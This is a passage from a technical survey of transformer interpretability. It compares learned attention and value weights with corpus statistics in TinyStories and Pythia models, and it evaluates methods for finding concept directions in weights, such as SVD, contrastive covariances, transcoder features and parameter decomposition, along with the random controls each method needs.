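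The theorem also covers small random starting weights, but only if the step size $\eta$ is at least $1/T$. Under that condition, the query-key bound is too loose to be informative at any step. If the weights started at exactly zero, a much smaller step size would make the bound informative. The random weights must also have a standard deviation of at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$ in this experiment. Language models commonly start with values around 0.02. The evidence that real query-key matrices resemble $\bar Q$ therefore comes from experiments.

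### A three-layer model trained on children's stories

Im and colleagues trained the simplified transformer on 65,536 TinyStories sequences, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They used batches of 2,048 sequences, which gives 32 steps per pass through the data, or epoch, and 3,200 steps in 100 epochs. They then compared the learned matrices with the predictions by cosine similarity,

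$$\cos(W, M) = \frac{\sum_{ij} W_{ij} M_{ij}}{\|W\|_F\, \|M\|_F},$$

which is 1 if the two matrices are equal up to a positive factor and 0 if they are orthogonal.

At the smaller step size, the lowest cosine at any checkpoint was 0.9995 for the query-key matrices, 0.9992 for the value matrices and 0.9985 for the output matrix. In a second model, trained for 10 epochs with a vocabulary of 10,000 word fragments, the lowest cosine was 0.9979. The directions matched almost perfectly for hundreds of times as long as the theorem guarantees, probably because the proof assumes the worst case for the size of $\bar B$. In real text its entries are tiny, so the predictions stay close to uniform for much longer.

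At the larger step size, every cosine was still at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. The loss fell from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35. In the leading terms, progress depends mainly on the number of steps times the step size. This product reaches 16 at the end of the slower run but after only 10 epochs of the faster one, so the nearly perfect cosines come from a stretch of learning equivalent to roughly the first tenth of the faster run.

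The squared cosine between the learned and predicted matrices is the share of the learned matrix's squared norm that lies along the predicted matrix, and the rest is the remainder. The remainder is 0.3 percent at a cosine of 0.9985 and 19 percent at 0.9. At 0.7 it is 51 percent, so about half of the learned matrix's squared norm can lie outside the predicted direction by the end of the faster run.

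A cosine of 0.7 is still far above chance, since two random 3,000-by-3,000 matrices typically have a cosine of about 0.0003. But a high cosine may come mostly from the most common words, because each row of $\bar B$ contains the frequency of its word as a factor and the cosine depends on squared entries. A word that is ten times as common as another can count a hundred times as much. Comparing the learned weights with a prediction based on word frequencies alone would show how much the word pairs add. The cosine also ignores overall scale, so these results support the predicted directions but do not test the predicted coefficients.

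### Removing the predicted terms

A matrix can match its prediction without having much effect on what the model does. To test the effect, Im and colleagues took the model from the faster run and removed each matrix's projection onto its predicted matrix, one matrix at a time. The loss rose from 5.349 to 5.350, 5.352 or 5.361 for the query-key matrices, depending on the layer. It rose to between 6.19 and 6.53 for the value matrices and to 8.29 for the output matrix, which is worse than uniform guessing.

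The theory predicts this order, because the leading terms grow as $s\eta$ for the output matrix, $s^2\eta^2$ for the value matrices and $s^4\eta^4$ for the query-key matrices. At this stage the model gets most of its accuracy from word pairs and from an almost even average over the context. The query-key matrices have a recognisable pattern, but removing it barely raises the loss. The experiment has no control that removes an equally large component in another direction, so the rise in loss may partly reflect the size of the deletion.

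### Pythia-1.4B

Im and colleagues then looked for the same patterns in Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The theorem does not apply to this model because Pythia has feed-forward layers, its tokens share dimensions, and its developers trained it with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient. Its matrices also differ in size from the predicted ones, so the comparison takes several steps.

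1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, and record its residual stream vector just before layer $l$. These vectors form the rows of a matrix $E_l$.
2. Multiply the query and key matrices of each head, and average the 16 products to get $A_l$.
3. Compute $E_l A_l E_l^\top$, which has one entry for each pair of tokens.
4. Compute $\bar Q$ from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and scale each row to length one.
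5. Compute the covariance matrix of each of the two token-by-token matrices, and take the cosine between the covariances.

To test the prediction for the value matrices, they compared the covariance of each layer's output vectors with that of $\bar\Phi^\top \bar B^\top$.

This procedure loses some information before the comparison begins. Averaging over heads can hide coefficients with opposite signs. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, so the plain product of the query and key matrices applies only when the query and key are at the same position. Each token also passes through the model alone, so the recorded vectors contain no information about context.

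The plots cover training steps 1 to 512. Early in this period, the layer outputs matched the prediction strongly in all layers, as did the attention matrices in all but the first. The match then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. The comparison of layer outputs gave very similar results with FineWeb, another collection of web text. Leaving out the feed-forward part of each layer changed the match noticeably only in the first layer. Im and colleagues hypothesize that early feed-forward layers may do something similar to the predicted value matrix.

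Im and colleagues also compared individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24, where the plotted similarities range from about 0.2 to 0.8. High similarity appeared later in training in layer 2 than in the other two layers. The heads came to differ most from one another in layer 13, which they interpret as a sign that heads specialise first in the middle of the model. Falling similarity is only indirect evidence of specialisation, because a head may have learned a new function or its weights may have drifted without affecting behaviour.

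### What covariances can hide

A covariance matrix of this kind records how similar the rows of a matrix are to each other, but not what the rows contain. Consider two words and the matrices

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A head with query-key matrix $A$ gives each word its highest attention score for itself, while a head with $-A$ gives each word its highest score for the other word. The two heads behave in opposite ways, but $AA^\top$ and $(-A)(-A)^\top$ are equal, so comparing covariances gives a perfect score of 1. Rearranging the key words in the same way for every query also gives a score of 1. A high score in Pythia therefore shows that words with similar rows in $\bar Q$ also have similar rows in the model, but not that they attend to the words $\bar Q$ predicts.

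For word vectors, a measure can ignore rotations without losing anything. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from a closed form for the embeddings that simpler methods such as word2vec learn from co-occurrence counts. If the normalised co-occurrence matrix is $\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top$, where $\Phi$ here holds its eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ its eigenvalues, the embeddings are the leading columns of $\Phi\Lambda^{1/2}$, up to a rotation that has no meaning. In a query-key matrix, however, rotating only the key side changes which words the head attends to, so the Pythia results are easier to interpret for the layer outputs than for attention.

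The cosine between covariance matrices is closely related to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between networks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) defines CKA as the cosine between centred matrices of pairwise similarities. CKA does not change under rotation or uniform rescaling, but it can be misleadingly low. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers reduced the CKA between two identical sets of vectors almost to zero by moving one data point in one set, without making the classes harder to separate. They also made the CKA between layers match values chosen in advance while barely changing the network's function. A drop in similarity during Pythia's training may therefore overstate how much the model has changed.

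Comparing $E_l A_l E_l^\top$ with $\bar Q$ directly would avoid part of the problem, since both have one row and one column per token. This would preserve the signs and the identity of the key words. Repeating the comparison with statistics from a shuffled text would show how much of the match comes from word frequency.

### After the first few hundred steps

A different experiment supports the idea that early attention depends on averages. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much attention each head gives on average from one type of token to another. They then replaced the heads of three Pythia models, including the 1.4B one, with these averages. Early in training, this did not change the loss on real text. The original and modified models diverged around the time the original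 learned induction, which is continuing a sequence by repeating what followed the same token earlier in the prompt.

Adler and colleagues take their averages from the model's behaviour, whereas Im and colleagues calculate theirs from the text. The experiment therefore shows that the early model makes little use of the particular context, but it doesn't show that the model's average attention equals $\bar Q$. The query-key terms also have little effect in the TinyStories model, and a loss that hardly depends on the attention pattern is a weak test of what that pattern is.

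The Pythia-1.4B comparison stops at step 512, about 0.4 percent of the way through training. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that the output matrices of three other Pythia models reorganise most between step 512 and about step 1,600. By the end of that period, a simple classifier can recognise categories such as animal nouns from the rows of the matrix. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50 percent (chance) to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly from step 60 to step 1,900 at Pythia's two million tokens per step.

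An early model may also contain information that doesn't show in its outputs. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", He and colleagues found that Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" above "are". When they passed the same internal vector through the finished model's output matrix, "are" scored higher. Predictions that look like bigram counts can therefore come from an undeveloped output matrix, even if the residual stream already contains the grammatical information.

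Fully trained models still use simple corpus statistics. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found small sets of parameters that make bigram predictions in such models, at sizes of up to a billion parameters. These sets are critical to performance even when they contain less than 0.2 percent of the parameters. A predicted term can therefore stay important after its share of a matrix has become small, and the cosine alone would not show this. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that a weighted sum of three simple heuristics explains over half of the variance in models' predictions at every point in training after the earliest stage. This result does not show how the weights produce those predictions.

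A match with corpus statistics is good evidence that the first patterns in the weights come from word pairs, shared neighbours and shared contexts. It can also be used to identify the terms of the sum without a hand-picked list of concepts. It is much weaker evidence about a finished model. Induction, for example, works for names that never occurred together in the training text. It depends on information about the current prompt that an earlier layer has written into the residual stream, and a table of average associations between words does not contain that information.

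## Finding the directions in a trained language model

Researchers use the model itself to find directions that corpus statistics cannot supply. They can start from its weights, its activations on selected prompts, a large dictionary of learned features, or a second round of training that splits the weights into parts. These methods can give different directions for the same model, and each can produce directions that do not represent any concept.

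### Singular vectors

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, o_i\, r_i^\top.$$

The vectors $r_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vectors $o_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are positive and sorted by size. When $W$ multiplies a vector $x$, term $i$ outputs $o_i$ scaled by $\sigma_i$ times the dot product of $x$ with $r_i$. In a value-output matrix, $r_i$ is a direction in the attended token's vector, and $o_i$ is the direction the head adds to the residual stream. In a query-key matrix, $r_i$ is a direction in the query token's vector, and $o_i$ is a direction in the key token's vector.

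The method needs only the weights, and its first $k$ terms are the best approximation to $W$ that a matrix of rank $k$ can give. But a good approximation need not use the model's concepts. Suppose a model stores two concepts along vectors $a$ and $c$, which have length one and a cosine of 0.5, and that $W = 3(aa^\top + cc^\top)$. Then

$$W(a+c) = 3(1.5a + 1.5c) = 4.5(a+c), \qquad W(a-c) = 3(0.5a - 0.5c) = 1.5(a-c).$$

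The singular vectors are $a+c$ and $a-c$, rescaled to length one, with singular values 4.5 and 1.5. The first is a blend that has a cosine of 0.87 with both concepts, and the second is the difference between them, so neither is itself a concept. Someone reading the singular values would conclude that the matrix has one strong concept and one weak one, although the two are equally strong. The SVD cannot return $a$ and $c$ because its vectors have to be perpendicular, and $a$ and $c$ are not.

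The SVD can also fail to identify perpendicular concepts. If $a$ and $c$ were perpendicular, $W$ would multiply every vector in their plane by 3, so any perpendicular pair in that plane would be a valid set of singular vectors. For a matrix of this form, the SVD identifies the concepts only if they are perpendicular and their coefficients differ in size.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) applied the SVD to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. They decomposed the value-output matrices in the last four layers of its image transformer and got 4,096 singular vectors. They named each output direction as follows.

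1. Pass the direction through the model's final projection, which brings it into the space that images share with text.
2. Subtract the average image vector from it, and the average text vector from every candidate concept, because CLIP keeps images and texts in separate regions of the space.
3. Choose the closest concept from ConceptNet, a list of 1.35 million words and phrases. Then add more concepts one at a time, preferring those that match the unexplained part of the direction and that resemble the concepts already on the list.
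4. Fit a positive coefficient for each concept.

Gentile and colleagues call the method data-free, although the average image vector in step 2 comes from a collection of captioned images.

Using five concepts per direction, the method described one head's top singular vector as "pink red", "red telephone" and three other concepts related to red. That head's top five singular vectors all concern colours. The method described another head's top singular vector with concepts including "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". But coherent names are only weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, because step 3 is biased towards concepts that resemble each other. Running the same steps on random directions would show how coherent the names are without any learned structure.

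Editing the model gives better evidence. Gentile and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. They had a language model pick out the singular vectors whose names concerned backgrounds or places, then set their singular values to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 percent overall and from 47.9 to 70.6 percent on the hardest group of pictures. Removing the same number of random singular values lowered the two figures to 72.0 and 45.1 percent. Removing whole heads, which an earlier method had selected from activations, gave 81.8 and 68.0 percent, so most of the gain did not require splitting the heads. In a second test, rescaling the singular values to suit a task improved accuracy on three image datasets by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

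Even with 50 concepts per vector, the names do not describe the vectors completely. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the rest may be noisy information that no concept describes. Another possibility, based on the example with $a$ and $c$, is that some of the rest is meaningful. A contrast such as $a-c$ needs a negative coefficient, which step 4 does not allow, so a meaningful vector can look partly like noise. The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of $o_i$ and $r_i$ together leaves $W$ unchanged. However, a sum with positive coefficients can describe only one of the two signs.

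The names also fit worse in earlier layers. One likely reason is that the final projection suits the output of the last layer. A language model's output matrix has the same limitation when an analyst uses it to name directions from early layers.

### Contrastive covariances

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can search for it directly. Lee and colleagues found the category subspace in Llama by comparing two sets of query-key pairs, one in which a feature matches and one in which it does not.

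1. Collect query vectors $q$ from one head. For each, find a key $k^+$ whose token has the same value of the feature as the query, such as the same category, and a key $k^-$ whose token has a different value. Keep everything else the same.
2. Average the matrices $q\,k^{+\top}$ to get $C^+$ and the matrices $q\,k^{-\top}$ to get $C^-$.
3. Compute the SVD of the difference $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$.
4. Count how many singular values are needed to reach 99 percent of the matrix's squared norm. This is the estimated number of dimensions of the feature. The matching singular vectors span its subspace among the queries and its subspace among the keys.

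The subtraction removes everything that does not depend on the match. Let the query token contain $B_1 z + B_2 y$ and the key token $A_1 z' + A_2 y'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are values of the chosen feature and $y$ and $y'$ are values of an unrelated one. If the features are independent and average to zero, the mixed terms vanish. The terms in $y$ are the same in $C^+$ and $C^-$ and cancel. What remains is

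$$\Delta C = W_Q B_1 \big(\mathbb{E}[z z^\top] - \mathbb{E}[z z'^\top]\big) A_1^\top W_K^\top,$$

where $z'$ is now a value that differs from $z$. Suppose $z$ is a list of $r$ plus or minus ones, with every list equally likely. The first expectation is then the identity matrix. The lists that differ from $z$ average to $-z/(2^r-1)$, so the bracket equals the identity times $2^r/(2^r-1)$. The rank of $\Delta C$ is therefore $r$, provided the head keeps all $r$ dimensions.

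Lee and colleagues tested the method on attention heads that they trained to find one item among 16. Two features, each with a known number of dimensions, identified the right item. The method recovered both dimension counts when their sum was less than the size of the head, which was 8 or 16. For a feature made of three signs, the projected keys formed the expected eight corners of a cube. Swapping both features between two keys moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less.

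The method failed when the features needed more dimensions than the head had. In those cases, the trained heads stored both features in overlapping directions, and the estimated dimensions were wrong. The random control also becomes less useful as the features take up more of the head's dimensions, because swapping a random subspace of nearly full size replaces almost the whole key.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the contrastive covariance for each of five categories had rank one, and the five resulting directions span a five-dimensional category subspace. Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and end with a question about which box holds one of them. A model can answer using either the object's position in the order or its identity. They examined nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30 percent of the time. The order feature usually had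 two or three dimensions, and the object feature nine or ten. Swapping either feature moved some of the attention and swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random subspaces of the same sizes had a negligible effect. The order test used objects that were not in the queries used to compute the covariance, so the order subspace is not tied to particular words. Lee and colleagues ran the same interventions on Qwen 3-4B Instruct but report those results only as plots.

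The directions from step 4 are vectors in the head's query and key spaces. A key-space direction $w$ corresponds to the residual stream direction $W_K^\top w$, because $w^\top (W_K x) = (W_K^\top w)^\top x$. We can rewrite the query and key matrices with an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ without changing what the model computes. This turns $\Delta C$ into $\Lambda\, \Delta C\, \Lambda^{-1}$, which has the same exact rank but can have different singular values, so the 99 percent count can change.

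The method finds only what differs in the comparison the analyst chooses, so if the matching items also tend to come earlier in the list, $\Delta C$ will contain position as well as category. The subspace it returns may also be coarser than the units the model uses. In the small trained heads with enough capacity, the model split each feature into independent coordinates, but the method returned the whole subspace.

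### Dictionary features connected through the weights

A learned dictionary can supply thousands of directions without a list of concepts. One kind is the transcoder, a network that learns to imitate a feed-forward layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the output. If $d'$ is the decoder vector of a feature in an earlier layer, the dot product $d' \cdot e$ measures the direct connection between the two features. This is a virtual weight, an effective connection computed by multiplying the matrices on the path between two units, and it does not depend on the prompt.

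In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use these connections to describe features by the tokens that activate them. Their method, WeightLens, goes through the model from the first layer to the last.

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Keep tokens whose result lies at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
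2. Compute the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers. For those at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, add the tokens that describe the earlier feature to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself, and keep it only if it activates the feature.

The third step is necessary because the first two let many accidental connections through. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, and its transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer. If the products followed a normal distribution, about one token would pass the first threshold by chance, and about 22 features in each earlier layer would pass the second.

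WeightLens needs no text beyond single tokens, but it relies on transcoders that were trained on a large amount of text. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma and 25.4 percent in Llama. A language model scored descriptions of about 250 features per layer of Gemma. WeightLens's descriptions generally scored higher than those based on activations for how clearly they identify what activates a feature. They scored lower for covering everything that activates it.

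Two Gemma features that respond to the word "all" show when the direct connections can be trusted. One is feature 8684 in layer 18, whose strongest tokens in step 1 are "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt "The team completed all", the embedding of "all" contributes 60.7 to this feature, and the next largest contribution is 8.4.

The strongest tokens for feature 8684 in layer 20 are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. On the same prompt, the embedding of "all" contributes only 8.9, and the layer 18 feature contributes 8.0. The virtual weight between the two features is very large, so step 2 still leads to the right word.

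Validation can also reject a real connection. Feature 9607 in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots. Its validated token is "receptor", which also appears often in the text that activates the feature most strongly. An earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted" is also strongly connected to feature 9607, but those words do not activate it on their own. Step 3 therefore removes them, and the description omits the plotting code. In another case, validation correctly removed question-and-answer pages from the candidates for a feature about insects that live on plants.

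Most features in the middle layers depend on context, so testing single tokens is of little use there. WeightLens also ignores the paths that run through attention heads. To study attention with the same dictionary, one can compute $d_1^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, d_2$, the coefficient between feature 2 in the query token and feature 1 in the key token. But a large coefficient may be due to interference between features that share dimensions.

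The dictionary itself can be wrong as well, and readable descriptions would not reveal it, as Korznikov and colleagues' near-random controls showed.

### Components learned from the parameters

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts chosen by their effect on the model's output. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025) learned components each as large as the whole model and used gradients to estimate which ones the model needed for a given input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published later that year, saved memory by using rank-one pieces of single matrices. It tested the pieces by removing random amounts of those that seemed unnecessary. Both methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models.

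Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model. Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, or in the MATS research programme. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

$$W_l = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta_l.$$

Each product $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent that takes its input along $V_c$ and gives its output along $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions need not be perpendicular, so the method can represent concepts in superposition. $\Delta_l$ is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the subcomponents.

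A separate network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token position. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there without changing the output, and a value of 1 means that one cannot. To test these estimates, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and $\Delta_l$ by any number between 0 and 1. The training objective has five terms:

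$$\mathcal L = \beta_1 \mathcal L_{\text{adv}} + \beta_2 \mathcal L_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

- $\mathcal L_{\text{random}}$ measures how much the output changes when the multipliers are random.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ measures the same change after an optimiser has looked for the most damaging multipliers.
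- $\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}$ penalises the total importance, so that each input needs few subcomponents.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}$ adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's frequency of use.
- $\mathcal L_\Delta$ keeps the part outside the subcomponents small.

The matrix $W = 3(aa^\top + cc^\top)$ shows why this objective can find concepts that the SVD misses. For the input $a$, the output is $3a + 1.5c$. Suppose later layers ignore any amount of $a$ or $c$ below 2. Removing $3cc^\top$ then makes no difference, so $3aa^\top$ is enough by itself. The first singular term alone would give $2.25a + 2.25c$, and later layers would wrongly detect $c$. The second alone would give $0.75a - 0.75c$, and they would detect neither $a$ nor $c$. Both singular terms are therefore necessary for this input, so the importance penalty favours $3aa^\top$ and $3cc^\top$.

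The output must stay the same for every combination of multipliers, which is a stricter test than checking that it stays the same when all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important.

The frequency penalty discourages two unrelated subcomponents with the same output direction from merging into one, which is possible because $UV_1^\top + UV_2^\top = U(V_1+V_2)^\top$. If each is fully important at a different set of 100 positions, the penalty is proportional to $200\log_2 101 \approx 1{,}332$ when they are separate and to $200\log_2 201 \approx 1{,}530$ when they are merged. The penalty does not always prevent merging. Bushnaq and colleagues found that some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether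 the input pointed along $V_c$ or against it.

A four-layer model with 67 million parameters has 24 matrices besides its embedding and output matrices. The method split these 24 into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. A token position needed 205 on average. The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model when $\Delta_l$ is left out. The last column gives the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

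| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0 gives a model about as good as the original was after 12 percent of its training. The difference in loss is small because loss falls slowly late in training.

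Adversarial multipliers do more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. It was about 67 when they set all the matrices to zero. When they searched for damaging multipliers, the divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Subcomponents judged unimportant can therefore still change the output a great deal in rare combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, which leaves open how robust a faithful decomposition should be.

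VPD also gave a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched. A more lasting difference is in feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. VPD kept using about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, by a stricter count than the one above, as the number available rose from half to four times the main setting. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

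For attention, the decomposition gives a sum over pairs. If subcomponent $c$ belongs to the query matrix and $c'$ to the key matrix, the query-key matrix of head $h$ at distance $\tau$ is

$$\sum_{c,c'} V_{K,c'} \Big[\big(R_\tau U^h_{K,c'}\big)^{\!\top} U^h_{Q,c}\Big] V_{Q,c}^\top,$$

leaving out the small $\Delta$ terms. $R_\tau$ is the rotation that encodes distance. The directions $V_{Q,c}$ and $V_{K,c'}$ are the same for all heads in a layer, while the number in square brackets is specific to each head. The sum can therefore describe a function that is spread over several heads without averaging their matrices.

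In the model's second layer, 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents remained in use, forming 720 query-key pairs. One pair is important at nearly every position and raises attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention in every head that had it, but removing other query subcomponents had little effect.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". Its activation is large whether the verb follows "she" or "it", but it is usually important only after words such as "it" and "there". This is because it interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for words such as "there" that often precede these verbs. A large activation alone therefore doesn't show that the model uses a subcomponent on a given input.

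The method needs text and a second training process with many settings to tune. The 67-million-parameter model is also far smaller than most models in practical use.

### How the source of a direction changes the picture

Two common ways to find a concept's direction can give very different results. One averages the differences between the model's activations on paired words, such as singular and plural nouns. The other averages the differences between the same words' rows in the output (unembedding) matrix.

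Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, compared concept directions with the unembedding spectrum. They computed the matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w \gamma_w\gamma_w^\top + 0.1 I$, where $\gamma_w$ is the unembedding row of token $w$ and $n$ is the number of tokens, and sorted its perpendicular eigenvectors from high to low variance. They then measured how each concept direction's squared length is distributed across these eigenvectors, using a score that is negative if the direction lies mostly along low-variance eigenvectors and positive if it lies mostly along high-variance ones.

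The tests covered 27 concepts in 17 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Directions from final-layer activations had a negative average score in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.28. Directions from unembedding rows had a mean score of 0.09 across the 11 models for which it was computed.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because random directions also have negative scores, between −0.16 and −0.28 depending on the model. In the two Llama 3.2 models, the top tenth of the eigenvectors accounts for about 31 percent of the variance but only 10 percent of a random direction's squared length. Compared with random directions of the same length, the activation directions lay further toward the low-variance end in 13 of the 17 models, all except the two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The mean difference was only −0.08.

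| Source of the direction | Model | Concepts | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.396 | −0.186 |
| Activation differences | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.272 | −0.175 |
| Linear classifier on activations | Qwen2.5-3B | −0.185 | −0.175 |
| Unembedding differences | Llama-3.2-1B | +0.103 | −0.124 |
| Unembedding differences | Gemma-2-2B | +0.073 | −0.117 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the linear classifier directions that Acharya and colleagues cite as independent support score almost the same as random directions. The sparse autoencoder features they also cite have average scores between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models, within the range of scores for random directions across models.

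The unembedding result has a clearer control. In each of four models, pairs of words that differ in a concept scored higher than 1,000 random pairs of tokens. Random pairs may contain more rare tokens than the concept pairs do, so random pairs matched to the concept pairs in token frequency would be a better control.

The two sources differ enough to affect a weight decomposition. If an analyst simplifies a model by keeping only the high-variance part of the unembedding spectrum, concept directions from unembedding rows will mostly remain, while those from activations may largely disappear. Unembedding rows suit questions about how a layer changes the predicted words. For studying a query-key matrix in the middle of the model, activations from just before the matrix's layer are a better source because the matrix multiplies them.

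### Choosing a method and its controls

The choice of method depends mainly on what the analyst already knows. Contrastive covariances suit a specific concept in a specific head, if prompts can isolate the concept. A dictionary is more useful for a broad search, especially if someone has already published one for the model. Singular vectors take little compute, so they are a reasonable first step, but some may not be concepts. Parameter decomposition suits questions about functions spread over several heads, if the model is small enough.

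Whatever the method, researchers should find the directions with one set of prompts and test them with another. Otherwise, a direction can test well because it fits chance patterns in the prompts used to find it.

Every method also needs a comparison with random directions, and the way one draws them affects the result. Uniformly random directions are often too easy to beat. A key vector in Llama 3.1-8B has 128 entries, so a random five-dimensional subspace contains on average only 4 percent of its squared length. Swapping such a small part of the vector will rarely change attention much, whichever directions the model uses. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations provide a harder test. One can draw them by multiplying random normal vectors by the square root of the activation covariance matrix.

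Another demanding control is the leading principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Lee and colleagues found that the order feature in Llama lies within the first few. Comparison with a random subspace therefore cannot show whether swapping the order feature has an effect because of what the feature represents or because it accounts for so much of the variation.

Sometimes the control should randomise only part of a method. Acharya and colleagues tested whether rescaling activations with $\Sigma$ helps to match concept directions between languages. For the control, they replaced the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with random ones and kept its eigenvalues. The real version beat a simpler method in 50.3 percent of cases, and the randomised version beat it in 51.0 percent, so the real eigenvectors gave no advantage.

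| Source of directions | What it needs | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Weights, and a list of concepts for naming | Name random directions in the same way; remove random singular values of similar size |
| Contrastive covariances | Prompts that differ only in the chosen concept | Shuffle the match labels and repeat the method; swap as many leading principal components |
| Dictionary features | A trained dictionary | Use a dictionary with random directions; train one on a randomised model |
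| Parameter decomposition | Text and a second training process | Decompose a randomised model; repeat with other random seeds |
| Unembedding rows | Pairs of words | Use random pairs with similar word frequencies |

One random draw is not enough, because results vary from draw to draw. With 99 draws, a direction that is no better than the random ones has a 1 in 100 chance of beating them all. If the analyst tests many concepts, some will pass by luck even with 99 draws, so the number of draws has to grow with the number of concepts.

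## Testing whether the remainder is noise

Once an analyst has chosen the concept directions, the rest of the weight matrix is the remainder. Analysts usually report its size as a share of the matrix's squared norm (the sum of its squared entries). But a weight affects the output only if the model's inputs have a component along the matching direction, and the squared norm does not measure that. A remainder therefore may or may not affect the output, whether it accounts for most of the squared norm or almost none of it.

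### Size and function

In the simulation by Bu and colleagues, 896 of the 1,000 directions lie outside the dictionary of concepts. Training starts from $W_Q = W_K = 0.1\,I$. These matrices act equally strongly in every direction, so about 90 percent of their squared norm is in the remainder. If a query token $x$ and a key token $y$ consist only of concept vectors, $Rx$ and $Ry$ are zero, so $y^\top M x$ equals $y^\top PMP\,x$ and the remainder contributes nothing to the score.

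The simulated word vectors also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry. At the initial weights, the noise in two different tokens typically changes their score by about 0.00003 through the remainder, while a concept vector that both tokens contain adds 1. The remainder has little effect only because the inputs have very small components in the directions it acts on. If two word vectors shared a component as long as a concept vector along one of the 896 outside directions, it would also add 1 to their score.

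Trained language models have a similar gap. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) compared the query-key matrices of five models with the attention scores they produce on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. Lee first subtracted each query's average score, which does not affect the softmax output. The table shows how many singular components the median head needs to reach 90 percent of the squared norm.

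| Model | Head size | Query-key matrix | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

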